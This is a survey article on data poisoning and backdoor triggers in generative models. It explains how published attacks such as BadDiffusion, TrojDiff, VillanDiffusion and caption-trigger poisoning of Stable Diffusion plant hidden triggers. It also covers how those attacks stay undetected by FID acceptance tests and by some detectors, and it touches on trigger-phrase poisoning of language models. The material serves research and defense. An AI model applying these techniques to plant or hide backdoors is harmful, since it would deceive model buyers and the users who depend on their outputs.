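# Backdoor triggers planted by data poisoning in generative models, and how defenders look for them

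## Generative models, poisoned data and triggers: the background

A generative model is a program that learns from examples, such as photographs or text, and then produces new items of the same sort. A backdoor in such a model is a learned link between a secret feature of the input, called the trigger, and an output chosen by an attacker. Without the trigger, the model works normally. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means adding harmful examples to the data the model learns from.

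Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, built a backdoored face generator. They took a public model that generates portraits from random noise and trained it further on celebrity photographs, a share of which they had poisoned. They also altered the training rule. The trigger was an eyeglasses-shaped pattern, which they added to the starting noise. The target, the output the attacker wants, was one fixed picture of a cat. The model produced faces from ordinary noise, but when the noise contained the eyeglasses, the most heavily poisoned version produced the cat almost pixel for pixel.

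Chou and colleagues assume that a company downloading this model will run the usual acceptance test. It will generate a batch of pictures, compute the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the generated pictures as a set are from real ones, and accept the model if the score is as good as the publisher promised. A lower score is better. The clean model scored 8.43, while the versions with 20%, 30% and 50% of their training examples poisoned scored 7.43, 7.25 and 7.51. All three poisoned versions would therefore have passed, and a buyer relying on FID would have had no warning. Their better scores may well be due to the 100 extra passes they had over the training data, rather than to the poisoning.

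### What each type of model takes in

A trigger has to sit somewhere in the input, and the input differs a good deal from one type of generator to the next.

An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses an input, such as a photograph, into a short list of numbers (the code), and a decoder that rebuilds the photograph from the code. Because the code is short, the encoder must discard detail and keep only what the decoder needs most, as Bauer and Bindschaedler explain in *Generative Models for Security* (2021). The input is the whole photograph, and a trigger in it can be as plain as a colored square in one corner. In a variational autoencoder, engineers train the encoder to produce codes that follow a bell curve. They can then generate a new picture without the encoder by giving the decoder a random code as its input.

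A generative adversarial network, or GAN, starts from random numbers too. Its generator turns a list of them, often a hundred or so, into a picture. During training, engineers alternately adjust a second network, the discriminator, to tell real pictures from generated ones, and the generator to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. The user of the finished product needs only the generator, and people seldom look at the list of numbers it starts from. In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) planted the first backdoors in autoencoders and GANs. They put the GAN's trigger in a single entry of that list.

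A diffusion model begins with a whole canvas of noise, one random number for every pixel value. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, describe the training. Engineers take a real picture x₀, mix in noise ε, and train a network to predict the noise from the mixture:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The value of aₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, often the thousandth, when almost nothing of the picture remains. At aₜ = 0.5, the picture and the noise each have a weight of about 0.71. Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise and repeatedly removing a little of the predicted noise until an image is left. The input is the starting noise or, for image repair, a damaged picture. Chou and colleagues found that their backdoors also worked for repair.

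*TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) argues that a trigger in the starting noise mostly does not matter in practice, because an attacker cannot set that noise on a victim's machine. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) had already considered this objection in *The Devil is in the GAN*. They note that a publisher can ship sample code with the model that puts the random number generator into a known state, and that an insider may control the inputs directly. They also expect a compliance officer who learns that a generator can produce illegal images to shut it down, whether or not anyone has triggered it. The objection seems right for a stranger attacking a copy on somebody's own computer, but it is much weaker where inputs arrive from outside, as uploaded pictures and written prompts do.

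A text-to-image model has two inputs, the prompt and the starting noise. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that guide the denoising network at each step as it makes the picture. The trigger can be a token (a word or a fragment of one) in the prompt. In the scenario of *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), the attacker tampers only with the text encoder.

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it: Pr(x₁) · Pr(x₂ | x₁) · Pr(x₃ | x₁, x₂), and so on. All the earlier text is therefore input, including any document the user pasted in, and a trigger phrase can appear anywhere in that text.

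### Poisoning, hostile inputs and backdoors

Poisoning without a trigger changes what a model does for every user. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, describe an attacker who edits training pictures so that two features appear together more often, while each feature alone stays exactly as common as before. Suppose that in a hypothetical set of 100 portraits, 50 people smile, 50 wear glasses, and 25 do both. After the edits, 35 do both, 35 do neither, and 15 fall into each remaining group. The two totals are still 50, but the correlation between smiling and glasses has risen from 0 to 0.4. Mohus and colleagues tested the method on a GAN and a diffusion model, using face and food pictures. The generators reproduced the false association, and FID stayed about the same. Because the attack needs no secret input, every large batch of output contains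 the evidence. A defender who counts the right pair of features will find it, but 40 labeled features make 780 pairs, and the attacker may have picked a feature that nobody labeled.

An attacker can create a hostile input without tampering with the model, by searching for an input on which a clean model fails. For an image classifier, the result is an adversarial example, a picture that the model misclassifies because of changes too slight for a person to notice. For a text-to-image model, it may be a prompt that produces images the developer meant to block. The attacker can exploit only weaknesses the model already has. Inspecting the training data will not help the defender, because the data has not been poisoned.

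A backdoor requires someone to interfere before or during training and someone to supply the trigger later. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on predictive models that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. The attacker can choose a trigger that no ordinary user would type and no ordinary test set would contain. Standard evaluations of a language model can therefore miss the backdoor, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes when it defines the attack.

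Backdoors were planted in classifiers before they were planted in generators. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector for US road signs on a dataset to which they had added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker, labeled "speed limit". The network classified more than 90% of stop signs with stickers as speed limits. When the sticker was a yellow square, the network's average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on clean data. Gu and colleagues then put a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. They considered a customer who hires a contractor to train a network, measures its accuracy on held-out pictures, and accepts it if the accuracy meets a set threshold. The FID test for the face generator is the same check applied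 to a different kind of model.

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for tampering with training data, while others include tampering with the training procedure. These are very different threats for a defender. In a data-only attack, the attacker changes only the training examples. In a controlled-training attack, the attacker also changes the loss (the error score that training tries to reduce), the procedure, or the weights (the numbers that training sets inside the model). *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) describes the attack behind the cat picture as data poisoning, but Chou and colleagues also rewrote the loss, so their result is poor evidence of what an outsider could do with poisoned pictures alone.

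"Trigger" also has two uses. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) applies the word to a hidden pattern in a generator's pictures that plants a backdoor in any classifier trained on them. Such a pattern is better called an output mark, because a trigger is a feature of the input and a filter on inputs cannot catch a pattern in the output.

### Where attackers and defenders stand

An attacker who only supplies data needs the least access. Large web datasets are often lists of web addresses, so an attacker who takes over some of the addresses can replace the pictures there after the list is published. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned pictures, for roughly $60. But the attacker must avoid alarming whoever trains the model, which is why most studies assume that no more than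 about 5% of the data is poisoned, according to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026).

A contractor or cloud service that controls the training can poison all of the data and rewrite the loss function, as long as the finished model passes the customer's tests.

Someone who publishes a finished model can do all this and also choose the architecture. *Backdoor Sentinel* describes EvilEdit, an attack that plants a backdoor by editing a small number of weights directly, with no training or data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on backdoors, also covers attacks that hide the backdoor in the architecture. Publishing a backdoored model can work because good generators take a lot of computing to train. Rawat and colleagues put the training of StyleGAN, a well-known face generator, at up to 40 days on a graphics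 processor, and they expected firms without such resources to download models from strangers. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which deals with language models that fill in masked words over several passes, assumes that the attacker can only send queries to the model after its release.

Mohus and colleagues write that all existing backdoor attacks on generative models need some control over the training process. That fits the early attacks on autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models, but it is wrong for language models. A GAN's training set holds only pictures, and the training code draws the random input numbers afresh each time, so an outsider who adds pictures cannot tie them to a particular input. Rawat and colleagues tried adding pictures alone, which in theory produces a generator that mixes the target into its ordinary output in proportion to the poison.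 They needed at least 10% poison to get a reasonable copy of the target, and by then the attack was easy to notice and the training had become unstable. In a language model's training data, a single document can contain both a trigger phrase and the text that should follow it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* studies an attacker who changes only a fixed number of training examples.

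Defenders differ in what they can get hold of.

| Defender | Attackers to reckon with | Training data | Architecture, weights and internal activity | Outputs for chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the data and trains from scratch | Data supplier | All of it | Yes | Yes |
| Owns the data, hires a trainer | Data supplier, trainer | Own examples, but none that the trainer added | Yes, on delivery | Yes |
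| Holds the weights of a downloaded model | Data supplier, trainer, publisher | Usually none | Yes | Yes |
| Has only query access | Data supplier, trainer, publisher | None | No | Yes |

Owning the data helps protect a customer against a supplier that tampers with it, but even inspecting every example won't reveal what a dishonest contractor did with the data.

Defenders who can only query a model are in the weakest position. Rawat and colleagues describe an almost trivial attack that exploits this: place a second generator beside the clean one, with a switch that sends triggered inputs to the second. Ordinary inputs still go to the clean generator, so sampling its outputs doesn't reveal the backdoor, but anyone who can inspect the architecture will see the extra branch. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers test defenses, also assumes that every defender has a trusted set of clean examples.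 A firm that downloaded a generator because it had no data of its own may not have such a set.

### The measures

A researcher who planted a backdoor knows the trigger and can compute everything below. A buyer who suspects one can compute only FID.

The poison rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, so 500 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000 is a rate of 5%. Rates in the literature range from 50%, in one version of the face generator, to 0.005%, which the TrojAI report cites as enough in some settings.

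The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target. If 1,000 prompts contain the trigger and 940 of the resulting pictures show the target, the rate is 94%. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it for classifiers, where the label either matches the target or does not. For a generator, someone has to decide which outputs count as a success. Fendley and colleagues allow rules such as "the output contains an insult", so success rates from different papers may not be comparable.

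When the target is one fixed picture, the measure is instead mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the output's pixels and the target's. For a two-pixel target of 0.2 and 0.8 and an output of 0.3 and 0.6, it is (0.01 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.025. With the eyeglasses trigger in the noise, the clean face generator's output had an error of 0.385 against the cat target. The error was 0.00326 at a poison rate of 20% and 0.0000167 at 50%, the latter corresponding to a typical pixel error of about 0.004.

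FID uses a standard image network to turn each picture into a list of features, then compares the averages and spreads of those features in the real and generated sets. With a single feature, it would be the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. For example, averages of 3 and 5 with standard deviations of 1 and 2 would give 4 + 1 = 5. A score means little unless it is compared with that of a clean model trained on the same data. The clean GANs of Rawat and colleagues scored 7.7 on handwritten digits and 51.4 on small color photographs.

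AUROC measures how well a detector's suspicion scores separate poisoned examples from clean ones. It is the chance that a random poisoned example scores above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three poisoned and four clean examples make 12 poisoned-clean pairs, and if the poisoned example scores higher in 9 of them, the AUROC is 0.75. When poison is rare, even a detector with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms. If 100 examples in a million are poisoned, a detector that flags 95% of poisoned examples and 1% of clean ones will flag 95 poisoned examples and 9,999 clean ones.

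## How altered training puts a trigger into autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models

A GAN's training data contains pictures but not the random numbers that the generator starts from. An attacker may want one secret list of those numbers to produce a cat, but if they can only edit the pictures, they can't include that list in the training data.

An attacker who only supplies data can still add copies of a target, such as a picture of a cat, to the training set. If the attacker adds p copies to n honest pictures, a generator that learns the whole set faithfully will produce the target in a share p/(p+n) of its output, regardless of the user or the input, as Rawat and colleagues note. With 1,000 cats added to 9,000 portraits, the share is 10%, and a customer who generates 50 pictures has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one cat. At a share of 0.1%, the chance would be only about 5%, but the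 generator reproduces the target poorly below the 10% that Rawat and colleagues needed. The attacker therefore gets a target that is either conspicuous or poorly reproduced, and has no trigger to control when it appears.

Stamping the trigger onto the training pictures does not help an attacker plant a backdoor in a generator. If some of the training portraits have an eyeglasses pattern on them, the generator learns to produce some portraits with the pattern, but adding the pattern to the input has no special effect.

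The same goes for a diffusion model that starts from noise, because its training code draws the noise without regard to the picture. In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) argue instead that ordinary data poisoning fails here because diffusion models learn the score function of the data (roughly, the direction in which to change a noisy picture to make it more like a real one) and not the distribution of the data itself. That reason looks incomplete, because poisoned data has a different score function from clean data, so the model does learn from the poison. But it cannot learn from pictures alone that the target belongs with one kind of noise.

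So the attacker also has to change the training code. A company is at little risk from a trigger in the noise if it collects its own pictures and trains on them with a clean copy of the standard code, but it doesn't have that protection if it outsources the training or downloads a finished model.

### Autoencoders: a different answer for stamped pictures

An autoencoder takes a picture as input, and that picture can contain a trigger. But ordinary training uses each picture as both the input and the target output. The code feeds in a photograph, compares the rebuilt photograph with the original, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. A supplier who adds photographs with a pink square in the corner therefore only trains the network to rebuild pink squares.

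Salem and colleagues changed the code so that the input and the expected output could differ. They trained normally on some batches. On the others, they stamped a colored square on every photograph and compared the output with the target instead of the input. They used every training picture both with and without the square, which is far more poisoned data than an outside supplier could slip in. For the celebrity photographs, which they scaled to 128 by 128 pixels, the square measured 20 by 20 pixels, or about 2.4% of the picture.

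They tried two kinds of target. One was a single fixed image, which the backdoored networks produced with almost no error. The other was the negative of whatever photograph carried the square, which is harder because the correct output changes with the input. On the celebrity photographs, the backdoored network produced negatives almost as accurately as its normal outputs, with a mean squared error of 0.0036 compared with 0.0031 on ordinary photographs.

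That 0.0031 is 0.00042 higher than the error of a clean autoencoder, an increase of about 16%. With the fixed image as the target, the error rose by 0.00077. Salem and colleagues call the difference negligible, and nobody would spot it by looking at the pictures. A customer could probably measure the 16% increase by comparing the model with a clean network of the same design and training data, but few customers who buy a model will have one.

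Some firms use autoencoders to look for fraud. They commonly flag any record that the network reconstructs badly, on the assumption that it differs from the normal records in the training data. Salem and colleagues warn that a backdoor could get past such a system. The attacker would presumably choose an accurate copy of the fraudulent record as the target output, which would keep the reconstruction error low.

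### GANs: a second discriminator

A GAN has no correct picture for any particular list of random numbers, so there is no answer to swap. During training, the generator gets feedback only from the discriminator's rating, so Salem and colleagues added a second discriminator. One compares real pictures from the normal dataset with what the generator makes from ordinary random numbers, and the other compares pictures from the target dataset with what it makes from triggered ones. The generator's score is the average of the two ratings, so it can only do well by producing normal pictures from normal inputs and target pictures from triggered inputs.

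Salem and colleagues used a value of −100 in the last place of the input list as their trigger. Ordinary entries come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so they almost never go beyond 5 in either direction, and no user will hit the trigger by chance. But a simple range check on the inputs would catch it. The researchers say other triggers would work, though −100 is the one they tested.

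On ordinary inputs, the backdoored GANs had an FID of 4.4 for handwritten digits, 8.7 for small color photographs and 5.5 for celebrity faces. The first score was 0.8% worse than a clean GAN's and the others were 1% to 2% better, differences too small to notice. In these tests, the target was part of the normal data, such as the digits 0 to 4. In another test, the trigger made a generator of color photographs produce handwritten digits instead, and these scored about 3.4% worse than a clean digit generator's.

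The attacker needs the original data and a complete training run with two discriminators, and the method works only for GANs.

### Adding a backdoor to a finished generator

Rawat and colleagues looked for a more general attack that needed less computation. They first defined the attacker's two aims as fidelity, meaning that triggered inputs should produce the target, and stealth, meaning that ordinary inputs should produce ordinary pictures.

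Some limits follow from these aims alone. A GAN's generator always turns the same list of numbers into the same picture, so each trigger, a secret list, can produce only one target. An attacker who wants a thousand different targets therefore needs at least a thousand triggers. If the targets look nothing like the normal data, perfect stealth also requires that ordinary sampling has zero probability of drawing a trigger. A single trigger meets this condition when the inputs are 100 numbers drawn from a continuous bell curve, because any one exact list then has probability zero. However, Rawat and colleagues prove that some lists very close to the trigger must also produce the target or something close to it.

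They then put both aims into the training loss:

L = L_stealth + λ · L_fidelity

The fidelity term, weighted by λ, is the squared difference between the target and the generator's output for the trigger. Suppose a small change to the weights would lower the fidelity term by 0.10 and raise the stealth term by 0.05. With λ = 1, the total falls by 0.05, so training moves toward the change. With λ = 0.1, the total rises by 0.04, so training moves away from it. In practice, the attacker does not have to choose λ carefully. Any value between 1 and 100 gave an effective attack on the GANs tested by Rawat and colleagues, who attribute this to the size of the networks. A generator with more than 2 million weights has ample capacity to learn one extra image.

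The attack has three versions. The first trains a generator from scratch and uses the normal GAN loss as the stealth term. The second, retraining, copies a finished clean generator and trains the copy. The attacker gives both generators the same random numbers and penalizes the copy if its pictures differ from the original's or if the trigger does not produce the target. The clean generator acts as the reference, so the attacker needs no training data. The third, expansion, adds units to some layers of a clean generator and trains only those units, leaving the original weights unchanged. It also needs no training data.

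| Generator | What the attacker needs | FID, handwritten digits | FID, small color photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 7.68 | 51.43 |
| Two discriminators, after Salem and colleagues | Training data and code | 9.71 | 54.31 |
| Combined loss, from scratch | Training data and code | 7.88 | 53.56 |
| Combined loss, retraining | A finished generator | 7.04 | 51.52 |
| Combined loss, expansion | A finished generator | 6.98 | 51.63 |

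The attacks that took less compute were also stealthier. Retraining and expansion left FID about the same or slightly better. The two-discriminator method made it 27% worse on digits, although Salem and colleagues had measured a loss of only 0.8%. The two teams used different GAN designs, so the gap may mean that the method's stealth depends on the model.

FID can miss changes to individual pictures, so Rawat and colleagues also compared each ordinary output with the picture the clean generator made from the same input numbers. On the color photographs, the sum of squared differences averaged 1.3 per picture after retraining and 0.003 after expansion. A buyer cannot repeat this comparison without the clean original. However, expansion leaves extra weights that someone inspecting the network may find.

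Rawat and colleagues used the same loss to backdoor a variational autoencoder, a digit generator and an audio GAN that makes one-second snippets of Bach piano music. The digit generator produced pictures of clothing whenever the first 50 of its 100 input numbers were zero, and the audio GAN produced a drum sound when given any of ten secret inputs. In the audio GAN, expansion changed the ordinary piano output far less than retraining did, by an average of 1.4 compared with about 3,029 on the same scale.

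The largest model Rawat and colleagues attacked was StyleGAN, which generates faces. StyleGAN converts its 512 random numbers into another list of 512 and copies that list to 18 places in the part of the network that makes the picture. They replaced the copying step with a layer that can send different numbers to each place. They trained this layer to keep making copies for ordinary inputs but to send the numbers for a stop sign when it received one secret list. This took less than a day on one graphics processor, compared with about 41 days to train StyleGAN itself. Ordinary faces changed by just over 2% per pixel on average. The stop sign had visible flaws but was easy to recognize. The new layer added 4.7 million weights to the original 26.2 million, an increase of 18%, which Rawat and colleagues consider substantial but not enough to arouse immediate suspicion.

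Firms download large models because training them is so expensive. Attackers can also start from a downloaded model, so the expense doesn't keep them out.

### Diffusion models: noise centered on the trigger

The methods for autoencoders and GANs rely on a point in training where a complete input leads to a complete output. Diffusion training has no such point, because the network receives a partly noised picture from a single step and predicts the noise in it. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) gives this as one reason the earlier attacks do not carry over. Another is that simply adding a trigger to the noise pushes its values outside the range the model normally handles.

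Chou and colleagues solved the first problem with BadDiffusion, the method behind the eyeglasses and the cat. They gave the target its own noising process, which ends in noise that contains the trigger. An ordinary training picture x₀ becomes √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε at step t, so the picture fades away and leaves noise centered on zero. For a poisoned example, the altered code starts from the target y and computes

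xₜ = √aₜ · y + (1 − √aₜ) · r + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where r is a training photograph with the trigger pasted onto it. As the target fades out, r fades in, and the last step is noise centered on r.

For example, at a step where √aₜ = 0.6, aₜ = 0.36. If a pixel is 1 in the target and −1 in r, the noised pixel has a mean of 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · (−1) = 0.2 and a variance of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. A pixel of 1 in an ordinary picture would have a mean of 0.6 and the same variance after noising.

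The formula is less exotic than it looks. Subtracting r from both sides gives

xₜ − r = √aₜ · (y − r) + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

This is the ordinary formula applied to y − r, so the attacker is running normal diffusion with the origin moved from zero to r. In the example, r is −1 and the target is 2 above it. Adding 60% of 2, or 1.2, to −1 gives 0.2, as before.

The training code must also change what the network learns to predict. When the finished model generates a picture, standard code scales the network's prediction and subtracts it from the noisy picture at each step. For ordinary noise, subtracting the predicted ε is enough. For triggered noise, each step must also remove a little of r, or the trigger would stay in the picture. The altered training code therefore teaches the network to predict ε plus a multiple of r for triggered noise, with the multiple set so that the standard code removes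 the right amount. For example, at a step where noising would shrink the picture to 99% of its previous strength, the code removes 1% of r. The attack suits a model posted online because it works with the user's existing software.

Neither change can come from the dataset, because the training code computes the noised pictures and the noise predictions as it runs. The poison rate here is the share of training pictures to which the code applies the altered loss, and the picture files themselves can be clean. A rate of 5% therefore does not mean that a supplier could get the same result by tampering with 5% of the files.

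### How much poison BadDiffusion needs

Chou and colleagues tested the method on a public model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs. They used two triggers, a gray box and a stop sign, with five targets each, and trained the model for 50 further passes over the data. The clean model's FID was 14.83. The backdoored versions scored between 8.1 and 9.9 at a poison rate of 5%, and between 7.7 and 12.9 at 20%. Lower FID is better, so comparing their scores with the clean model's would not have revealed the backdoor.

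Chou and colleagues conclude that a 5% poisoning rate is sufficient in most settings, but the triggered pictures at that rate were still rough. They measured the structural similarity between output and target, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.65 at 5%, was above 0.9 at 10%, and was almost 1 at 20%. An attacker who wants an exact picture would choose 10% or 20%, though one who only needs something recognizable might settle for less. Longer training also makes up for a low rate. When they trained from scratch for 400 passes with a gray box as the trigger, 5% gave nearly perfect copies of both targets they tried, but the FID was about 18, worse than the public model's.

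The improvement in FID at low poisoning rates is hard to interpret. As a control, Chou and colleagues trained the clean model for 50 more passes on clean data. They report an FID of about 28.59 and describe it as better than the original 14.83. Lower scores are better, so either the number or the description must be wrong. The control therefore doesn't establish whether the gain came from the extra training.

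The triggers in these experiments were large. The gray box was 14 pixels wide in an image 32 pixels wide and covered almost a fifth of it. When Chou and colleagues shrank the box to 4 pixels, the error for one target, a hat, was 0.233, close to the 0.241 of a clean model, so the backdoor barely worked for that target. The stop sign trigger depended less on size. Some later attacks use no visible pattern. The triggers in *UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), for example, are too faint for people to see.

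### Other targets and other samplers

Chen and colleagues weaken the noise before they add the trigger, to keep the input in its normal range. In their main setting, each input pixel is 0.4 times the trigger plus 0.6 times the noise, so a trigger pixel of 1 and a noise value of 0.5 give 0.7. During training, their network still learns to predict plain ε. For triggered inputs, the attacker needs a special version of the generating code that applies the correction to remove the trigger.

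This seriously limits the attack, because a stranger who posts only the weights cannot count on the victim's computer running the special code. The attack is more practical for a contractor who supplies both the model and the software, or through a service that the attacker partly controls.

TrojDiff's contribution is its range of targets. In a generator trained on ten kinds of small photographs, the trigger could produce one fixed picture of Mickey Mouse, or various handwritten eights, which are not part of the normal data. It could also produce horses, which are one of the ten normal kinds. Horses are the hardest of these targets for a defender to detect, because each triggered output is an acceptable picture that a filter for strange outputs would not flag. Inspecting the training data would not help either, because the altered code reuses the horses already in it.

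Chen and colleagues ran the outputs through a classifier. When a Hello Kitty picture was blended into the noise, the classifier labeled 90.1% of the outputs as horses. It recognized 90.0% of real horse photographs, so the attack did about as well as this test could show. With a white square in the corner instead, the rate was 79.3%. For the handwritten eights, both triggers succeeded more than 99% of the time. In a test with a faster way of generating pictures, the success rate was still zero after 20,000 training steps but had reached 85.9% after 50,000.

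Chen and colleagues also trained a clean model further as a control, which makes their figures easier to interpret than those for BadDiffusion. The public model had an FID of 3.18. After further training on clean data, it had 4.60, and the backdoored versions had between 4.59 and 4.81, so nearly all of the deterioration came from the extra training. A buyer who compared a backdoored copy with the published 3.18 would see a worse score, but a clean fine-tuned copy would score about as badly.

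BadDiffusion's backdoor also depends on the buyer's choice of sampler, the procedure that turns the network's noise predictions into a picture. The original sampler takes many small steps and adds a little fresh randomness at each. Newer samplers need far fewer steps, and many add no randomness. When Chou and colleagues tried three of the newer samplers at a poison rate of 10%, the backdoor practically stopped working. The error against the target was between 0.11 and 0.13, compared with below 0.01 for the original sampler.

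BadDiffusion trains the network for a random sampler, so the trigger never fully goes away when the sampler has no randomness. As Chou and colleagues write the equations in VillanDiffusion, a sampler without randomness applies the network's prediction at half the strength, so the part of the prediction that removes the trigger must be twice as large to have the same effect. VillanDiffusion makes the type of sampler a setting in the loss.

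It also replaces the fixed weight 1 − √aₜ on the triggered picture with a general function of the step. The function only has to start near 0, so that the process begins at the target, and end near 1, so that it finishes at the trigger. This extends the attack to models with other noising schedules, including those that hide the picture by adding noise without ever fading it. The attack also works on latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed version of the picture.

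On CIFAR-10, a poison rate of about 10% was enough to plant the backdoor with all the samplers tested, and with one of the triggers, FID stayed below the clean model's score even at much higher rates. On 256×256 images of celebrity faces, a 20% rate planted the backdoor, but FID rose by 25% to 85%. Chou and colleagues believe longer training would lower it, but they did not test this. Comparing FID scores can therefore sometimes help a buyer detect a backdoor, at least if the buyer knows what a clean model should score.

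VillanDiffusion shows that defenders cannot rely on changing the sampler. The change may disable a backdoor made for another type of sampler, but an attacker can train one for whichever sampler is most popular.

### Moving the trigger out of the noise

*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) expresses three of these attacks, including VillanDiffusion, as one formula with different coefficients. In each, the trigger shifts the noise away from its normal center, and the network learns a second path, from the shifted noise to the target. A defender can search for such a shift without knowing which attack produced it.

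*BadRSSD* (2026) describes an attack on diffusion models trained both to generate pictures and to learn useful internal descriptions of them. These models first convert each patch of a picture to a short code by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which patches differ most. In one configuration, a patch with 768 color values becomes a code of 48 numbers. The model adds and removes noise in this code and then converts the result back to pixels.

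The attacker shifts the code of a stamped picture until it equals the code of the target. If two of the numbers in the code are 2 and 5 for the stamped picture and 3 and 1 for the target, the shift is +1 and −4. The rest of the model then processes the stamped picture as if it were the target. This again requires control of the training code. Clean pictures keep the normal loss, while the 5% that are poisoned get a separate loss with three parts, which match the codes, match the finished pixels, and spread out the network's internal descriptions. According to *BadRSSD*, this spreading keeps poisoned and clean pictures statistically alike.

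The attack succeeded on about 95% of triggered inputs at the 5% rate, and three existing defenses did little against it. A detector that compares the statistics of clean and poisoned inputs had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.95 against BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, but only 0.58 against the new attack. A method that searches for the trigger by optimization detected 82% to 100% of BadDiffusion backdoors, but only 5% to 18% of the new attack's. The failure is not very surprising, because the tests come from the paper that introduced the attack, and the defenses look for the kind of input shift that the attack avoids.

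*BadRSSD* states that the model also puts triggered inputs through the code-shifting step when it is in use. If so, the attacker must also alter the generating software, as with TrojDiff, and part of the backdoor lies outside the trained weights. A buyer who loads the weights into trusted software may not face the same attack. Anyone who runs the publisher's code with the model should inspect both.

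*Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (Al Nahian, 2026) describes an infected diffusion model that passes a backdoor to downstream models without the attacker taking part in their training.

### Where the dataset does hold the input

When the training data contains the model's input, an attacker can plant a trigger without altering the training program. Someone who supplies pairs of damaged and repaired photographs can add a trigger to the damaged one and replace the repaired one with the target. Someone who supplies captioned pictures can likewise put a trigger in the caption and use the target as the picture. Chou and colleagues used caption triggers when they extended VillanDiffusion to Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model. For a trigger in the noise, they had to rewrite the noising formula and the expected answer, but for a trigger in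 the caption, the poisoned part of their loss is the normal loss, computed on the target picture and a caption that contains the trigger. An unmodified training program would compute the same loss if its data included that pair.

The researchers did not test how few poisoned pairs would be enough to plant the backdoor. In their experiments, each training example counted twice, once with its own picture and caption and once with the target picture and the triggered caption, which is equivalent to poisoning half of the pairs in a dataset. They left the text encoder unchanged and tried ten triggers on two datasets, one of celebrity faces and one of 833 Pokémon pictures.

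The attack's success depended on how far the trigger moved the caption in the text encoder's numerical representation. A nonsense word moved it a long way in both datasets, and the backdoor worked well. An ordinary English word moved it a long way among the celebrity captions but not among the Pokémon captions, where the network could not distinguish triggered captions from clean ones and the attack did badly. When a trigger moves the caption too little, the target tends to appear with or without the trigger, and any user might notice it. Attackers therefore have good reason to prefer odd words, which are also easier to find in a list of captions.

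## How triggers get into text-to-image models

In a text-to-image model's training data, each caption is an input and its picture is the intended output, so a supplier can teach a false link just by pairing them wrongly. Standard training adjusts the network to reduce the error of its noise prediction:

‖ε_θ(xₜ, t, c) − ε‖²

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction, based on the noisy picture xₜ, the step t and the encoded caption c. The formula doesn't check whether the caption describes the picture. If half of the pictures captioned "a photo of a garbage truck" show something else, the network will learn that mixture, and about half of the pictures it generates from that caption will show something else too.

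### Mislabeled pictures and ordinary training

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, tested the effect of poisoned examples without changing the training or generation code. As in the stop-sign attack on classifiers, they stamped a pattern on some pictures and gave those pictures a false label. The pictures came from ImageNette, a ten-class set that includes golf balls, French horns and garbage trucks. They then trained Stable Diffusion further on the poisoned set.

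Pan and colleagues poisoned a dataset of ten image classes, with garbage trucks as the target class. They stamped a small black-and-white square on 10% of the pictures from the other nine classes and captioned each of these "A photo of a garbage truck". They left the pictures of real garbage trucks unchanged. After training a text-to-image model on this data, they generated 1,000 pictures from the same caption and sorted them with image classifiers. Of these, 54% showed the wrong object with the square, 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the square, 26.1% showed a garbage truck without it, and 0.5% showed the wrong object without it.

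The 19.4% figure is surprising because no training picture showed a garbage truck with a square on it. The model had learned to associate the square with the caption, whatever the object. Pan and colleagues separated the causes in two further experiments. When they changed captions but stamped nothing, the model produced wrong objects without squares. Stamping correctly captioned pictures made it produce the square but no wrong objects.

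In total, 73.4% of the generated pictures had the square. Pan and colleagues call this amplification, and in their charts they compare it with the share of poisoned pictures among the training pictures that have the target caption. This baseline is fairer than the overall poison rate of 10%, because the poisoned pictures all have that caption. With ten classes of 100 pictures each, 90 stamped pictures would join 100 real garbage trucks, a share of 47%. The increase from 47% to 73% is much smaller than the roughly sevenfold increase over 10%. The table uses the same baseline for two datasets. The second, Caltech15, has 15 classes and binoculars as the target.

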